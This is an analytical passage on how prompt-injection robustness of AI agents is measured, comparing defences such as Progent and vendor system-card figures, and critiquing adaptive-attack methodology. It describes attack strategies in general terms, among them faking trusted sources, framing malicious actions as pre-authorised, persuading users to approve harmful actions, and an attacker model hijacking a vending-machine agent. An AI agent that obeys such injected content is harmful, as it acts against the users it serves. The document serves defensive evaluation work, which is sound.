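Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and an ordinary program checks every call against them. The rules can change as the agent works, since it may turn out to need another tool. An attacker can use an injection to try to get the rule-writing model to permit more, or to misuse a call that is already permitted. Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so a payment to the wrong account may look like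 any other payment.

AutoDojo did little better than the standard attack against Progent, but the test was easier for Progent than it appears, because the attack had adapted to a slightly different defence. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their injections against a version of Progent whose rules came from an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then measured ASR against a version that used GPT-4o. Although Progent otherwise reduced utility only a little, on AgentDyn it reduced GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 6.7%.

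Ma and colleagues consider CaMeL and ROPE the most robust defences they tested. Four of the six researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

### A protocol for system-level defences

Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in system-level defences rests too heavily on static benchmarks. They overstate this in their abstract by saying that all these defences have had only static tests, because they later describe adaptive tests by Progent's developers, with an attack success rate of about 0.5% to 4.2%. But nobody had applied the same adaptive test to all the defences, so Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for this.

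It calls for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and an attacker who knows the defence's rules. The attacker should try four approaches:

- optimising the injection against the defence
- making untrusted data appear to come from a trusted source
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for side channels

The tester reports ASR, utility compared with the undefended agent, the extra computation, and how often the defence asks the user for approval. The last measure is a useful addition because a defence that refers every payment to Maria could have a very low ASR in a test and still fail once she starts approving requests without reading them.

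Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites with every attacker goal, which gave 160 cases, and ran the whole test three times.

| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
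| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, though average utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because the test covered only a small part of the protocol and used a single handwritten attack template that didn't change in response to failures. The template presented the malicious action as already authorised, to try to get Progent's rule-writing model to permit it.

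Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Running the same template on the undefended agent would have helped to settle this, but they didn't include that test. If the template rarely worked without Progent, its 2.6% ASR is almost no evidence of how well Progent works.

Workspace is also uninformative, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary.

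### What two adaptive results need in common

The word "adaptive" covers very different amounts of effort in these studies.

| Study | What the attacker learns from an attempt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search attack | The agent's response and, for detectors, a confidence score | Up to 800 queries for each case |
| Ma and colleagues | How many user tasks the injection hijacked | Six new injections for each goal and tampered text |
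| He and colleagues | What the defended agent did | Different for each of the six attacks |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Nothing | One handwritten template |

Even the numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable. If ten user tasks involve the same bill, AutoDojo's six injections require 60 agent runs, not counting the injections it starts with. He et al. report that successful attacks took a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against Meta SecAlign, but an iteration means something different in each attack. The medians also exclude failed attacks.

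Hong and colleagues already ask for the same model, attack, defence, dataset and judge before comparing two scores. For an adaptive attack, naming the program isn't enough. A paper should also state:

- what the attacker knows about the defence and the user's request
- what the attacker sees after each attempt
- the number of runs of the defended agent, including failed searches, and the ASR at several points along the way
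- which model writes the injections and which attacks it starts from
- whether each injection has to work for one request or many, and whether the test includes requests held back from the search
- how the researchers chose the cases
- whether the score is for one attack, an average, or the share of cases that any attack broke

The undefended agent should face the same attacker with the same budget.

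## Developers' own figures and tests kept private

Language model developers publish their own prompt-injection figures in system cards, the documents released with a new model describing its abilities and safety tests. Each developer usually picks its own attacks and omits some of the test conditions readers would need to compare results. The main exception in 2026 is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which Anthropic ran on its own models and several competitors' models.

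### The Gray Swan benchmark

The results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Anthropic had dropped an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement came from a partnership of Gray Swan, Anthropic, other developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. They built it as follows:

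1. Participants in a red-teaming competition looked for injections that would make leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. The 28 scenarios covered coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.
2. The partners removed duplicate attacks.
3. They kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the models in the competition.

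Anthropic writes "we selected" when describing the last step, and "we" could mean Anthropic alone or the whole partnership. Either way, Anthropic helped build the test on which its own model scored highest.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
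| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic names only one of the models that the participants attacked, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable with the others because it was a target. The benchmark dates from the first quarter of 2026, and Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models came out in July, so the participants presumably weren't attacking any of them. That makes the comparison between these models fairer, but it also means that the benchmark tests them with static attacks developed against other models.

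Anthropic tested the Claude models without the extra safeguards in its products, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference can only have helped the competitors, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. A more serious concern is that some developers may have trained their models on attacks from the Gray Swan competition. Anthropic says the environments in its own browser test never appeared in training, but doesn't say the same about the Gray Swan attacks.

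The small differences near the top of the table probably mean little. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would be about two successes if Anthropic tried each of the 1,130 attacks once. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%, or about 35 successes on the same assumption. That gap is too large to dismiss, but the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could easily be chance.

### What repeated attempts reveal

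If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5 this gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, while Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding can't account for the whole difference, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

A figure below the one expected from independent attempts suggests that successes cluster in the same cases. If attacks always succeeded in one case in 500 and never in the rest, the success rate would be 0.2% after one attempt and would stay there however many more were made, because further attempts would only succeed in the same case again. The result for Opus 5 lies between this extreme and full independence. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the fifteen attempts are different attacks or repeats of the same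 one, which would affect how strongly the successes cluster.

The table compares independent and reported figures for several tests. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last two rows come from separate tests in Anthropic's card and show the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack.

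| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
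| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

For Opus 4.5, the attack success rate after ten attempts is close to what we would expect if each attempt were independent, but the rate after a hundred is far below it. More than a third of the cases apparently withstood all hundred attempts. Nobody could have worked this out from the single-attempt rate, and the ten-attempt rate is only weak evidence of it.

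The computer-use test is the most extreme example. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time on average, but all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. Someone who uses an assistant for a similar task would face a roughly 7.5% chance that a single attack succeeds. No attack succeeded in the other 13 scenarios.

The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models seem. A single attack was about 16 times as likely to work on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Opus 5, but after fifteen attempts the ratio was ten. A developer that reported its own single-attempt rate beside a competitor's fifteen-attempt rate would make its model look safer by comparison than it is. Anthropic avoids this by giving both figures for both models.

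### Anthropic's adaptive tests

Anthropic agrees with Nasr and colleagues that static benchmarks can give false confidence, and cites their paper. Its card therefore includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. These are the coding results, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and extended reasoning switched on:

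| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | With probes, attempts | With probes, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Probes, which are detectors that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them, seem to help Opus 5 considerably. With Mythos 5, however, the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to eleven. A detector that only flags suspicious text is unlikely to make the model more vulnerable, so the rise is probably noise and gives some idea of how much these counts can vary between runs.

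Anthropic describes the attacker in these tests as unusually powerful, since it can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. But in the coding test, Shade practised against earlier models before Anthropic ran it on the new ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was among the models it practised on, part of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% could come from Shade having adapted to Opus 4.8 but not to Opus 5. In earlier cards Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the card came out, and its results would be better evidence than the coding test of how the model withstands a determined attacker.

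Anthropic's private browser test has 129 environments and allows ten attempts in each. Attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded in 11 environments against Opus 5 with reasoning and no safeguards. In auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, they succeeded in none. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on this result.

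Zero successes in 129 environments is compatible with an attacker succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar ones, by the same calculation that gave 0.48% for 629 cases. Anthropic doesn't report whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode had blocked them. It also doesn't report benign utility for auto mode in this test, so a reader can't tell how often the classifier would stop Maria's assistant from doing something she wanted. The result is good evidence that auto mode blocks these attacks, but it isn't enough to call the problem "solved".

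### OpenAI's tests and three different rankings

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks before Anthropic's, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known injections in connectors, which link the model to outside services. Sol scored 0.910 against stronger attacks on search and function-calling. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases or attempts either score is based on. Later models can't improve on the perfect score.

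OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, according to its *GPT-Red* (2026), which is partly why OpenAI developed a stronger attacker. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, is a model that writes attacks, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trains it together with a group of defending models, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish the user's task. The attacker therefore keeps looking for new attacks as the defenders improve, much as in the adversarial training that remained effective for image classifiers.

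OpenAI has trained every production release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks, and it also uses GPT-Red to test its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August update to the GPT-5.6 card in which Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. The direct figure shows that the training worked against this attacker, but it is less informative about attackers that use strategies GPT-Red never found.

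The three GPT-5.6 models ranked in a different order in each of three tests. The table gives the attack success rate, assuming OpenAI's figure of 0.910 means 9.0% of attacks succeeded.

| Model | OpenAI, search and function-calling | OpenAI, indirect attacks in the August update | Gray Swan, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 9.0% | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 5.4% | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 10.3% | 2.94% | 43.9% |

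Luna is the most resistant model in the August test and by far the least resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark. It also resisted all 40 of the original AgentDojo cases that Chang and colleagues ran. The differences in OpenAI's own tests are small and, because the sample sizes are unknown, may be due to chance. But a customer who chose Luna for its 2.94% would get a model that was more than twice as easy to hijack as Sol on Gray Swan's attacks. Training on GPT-Red's attacks could explain this pattern if the smallest model learned to resist those attacks without becoming equally resistant to others, though nobody has tested this.

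### What the 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol leaves open

OpenAI released another system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. 鲍 reports in a Chinese article, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80% on indirect prompt injection in tests that used GPT-Red. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so these aren't its newest models.

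GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% and GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Gray Swan's benchmark don't show which model is safer. On that benchmark, the attacker had fifteen attempts and succeeded 20.0% of the time. If 97.13% is the share of single attempts that GPT-6 Sol resisted, then 2.87% succeeded. After fifteen attempts, the success rate could be anywhere from 2.87%, if the same cases succeed every time, to about 35%, if all the attempts are independent. The older model's 20.0% falls within that range. Even this range assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts.

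An outsider who wanted to compare GPT-6 Sol with Opus 5 would need to know at least:

- how many scenarios and attacks the test contained, and how many attempts OpenAI allowed
- whether GPT-Red developed the attacks against GPT-6 Sol or an earlier model
- whether training had included those scenarios, or attacks from the same version of GPT-Red
- which safeguards were running
- how many user tasks the model completed under attack

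Even complete answers would only explain the difference between two tests. Running both models on the same attacks would be much better. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that real attackers can't use it. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents other developers from testing their models with it. CAISI or the UK institute could run it on several companies' models and publish only the scores. There is precedent for sharing attacks with both institutes, since they helped build the Gray Swan benchmark.

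### Google's missing rates

Google has explained its method in more detail than its results. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an agent that summarises an email containing a request for private information. Automated programs keep rewriting the email based on the agent's responses, and Google then measures how often the resulting attacks work. It makes the programs as strong as possible because a weak attack reveals little about the risk. In a later post on its office software, Google says that specialised teams also attack its systems by hand.

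SecurityWeek reported that adapting the attacks to the defence raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from its automated program. However, VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in early 2026 and found that Google claimed greater resistance in the card for Gemini 3 without giving a rate. A relative claim like this can be accurate but can't be used to compare Gemini with Claude or GPT, because a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both halvings.

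### The case for and against withheld test sets

The main argument for keeping a test private is that it prevents developers from training on the inputs and overfitting the benchmark. For this reason, the company Lakera published the code and results of its Prompt Injection Test (PINT), an early benchmark for detectors, but withheld the inputs. The 3,007 English inputs include known attacks, ordinary chat messages, long documents and harmless texts that resemble attacks. Other companies and researchers can ask Lakera for access or for a score.

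Lakera also sells a detector, Lakera Guard, and promises never to train it directly on any PINT input. Some of PINT's attacks come from Lakera's own database, which includes texts that players typed into Gandalf, its prompt-injection game. Lakera could train the detector on other texts from that database without breaking its promise. Fomin's detectors often did much better on a collection after training on other texts from the same source, so Lakera Guard could have the same advantage over its competitors.

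Some of PINT's inputs come from public datasets, and any competitor may have trained on those texts before PINT existed. Lakera says that no model is directly trained on the benchmark, but it can only vouch for its own models.

Keeping a test private also hides its mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could correct AgentDojo's faulty cases only because those cases were public. Had AgentDojo been private, agents would have kept failing those cases because of the test's own errors, and their developers would have had no way to object.

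Keeping a test private also protects less against overfitting than it seems to. A company that submits thirty versions of its detector and keeps the one that scores best has tuned it to the hidden inputs without reading them. The test's owner can limit this by publishing the number of submissions.

These objections are better reasons to change who holds the test, and for how long, than to abandon secrecy. The holder shouldn't sell defences. It could let outsiders check a random sample of cases for faults, then release the whole set once a new one is ready. The US and British institutes are close to suitable holders, though outsiders can't inspect the attacks they developed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

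### Public contests and what happens to their attacks

Contests are a good source of fresh attacks because participants can see what a defence stops and try something else. LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which people wrote emails to hijack a simulated email assistant. Participants adapted their attacks while the contest ran, but the published emails are a fixed dataset that was not adapted to any defence developed later. A developer can also train a defence on some of these emails, and testing it on the rest would then exaggerate how well it handles new attacks.

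A large collection doesn't solve this problem. LLMail-Inject has about 52,000 attack texts for each of its four scenarios, whereas Gray Swan's benchmark has about 40 for each of its 28 scenarios, so the smaller collection probably tests a wider range of situations. But Gray Swan's benchmark is ageing too. Its attacks were new to the models in the competition, but the partners chose them partly because they worked on many of those models, and developers have most reason to train against such attacks.

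OpenAI rebuilt the arena of a public competition on indirect prompt injection, apparently the one that Gray Swan's benchmark builds on, and tested GPT-Red there on scenarios outside its training set. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In the 2025 contest with more than 500 participants, people had done better than the search program. The two comparisons count human success differently, so they don't measure how much the programs improved between them.

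OpenAI reused the scenarios but had GPT-Red write new injections for them, which avoids some of the problem with old attacks. Models can still overfit to the scenarios if developers train on them for long enough. Outside the arena, GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

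### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

Fifteen separate attempts are different from one long conversation, in which the attacker can build on each reply. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with both single prompts and conversations. SC Media gives these attack success rates, among others:

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
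| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models' order changes between the columns. Amazon's Nova Micro is the easiest of these five models to attack with a single prompt, but it resists attacks in conversations better than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also swap places, although that could be chance. Cisco used 1,456 conversations in all, or about 97 per model if it divided them evenly, and a gap of 8.5 points is within the usual variation for samples of that size. The changes involving Nova Micro are much too large to be due to chance.

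Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, a bigger difference than between many models. A score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would therefore be close to meaningless without the reasoning setting.

Cisco calls these attacks prompt injection, but many of its prompts are jailbreaks, which seek content such as hate speech or certain kinds of specialised advice. The florist's case is different because Maria's assistant reads the newsletter without conversing with its author. The results support using more than one kind of test, but they don't show which of these models would best resist an injection in an email.

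Cisco recommends that developers publish conversation results for every release, broken down by the attacker's strategy, and review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that limit. Cisco also concludes that companies need protection outside the model, such as monitoring and runtime filters. It sells such products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but any developer could check the case for publishing both rates by running the two tests on its own models.
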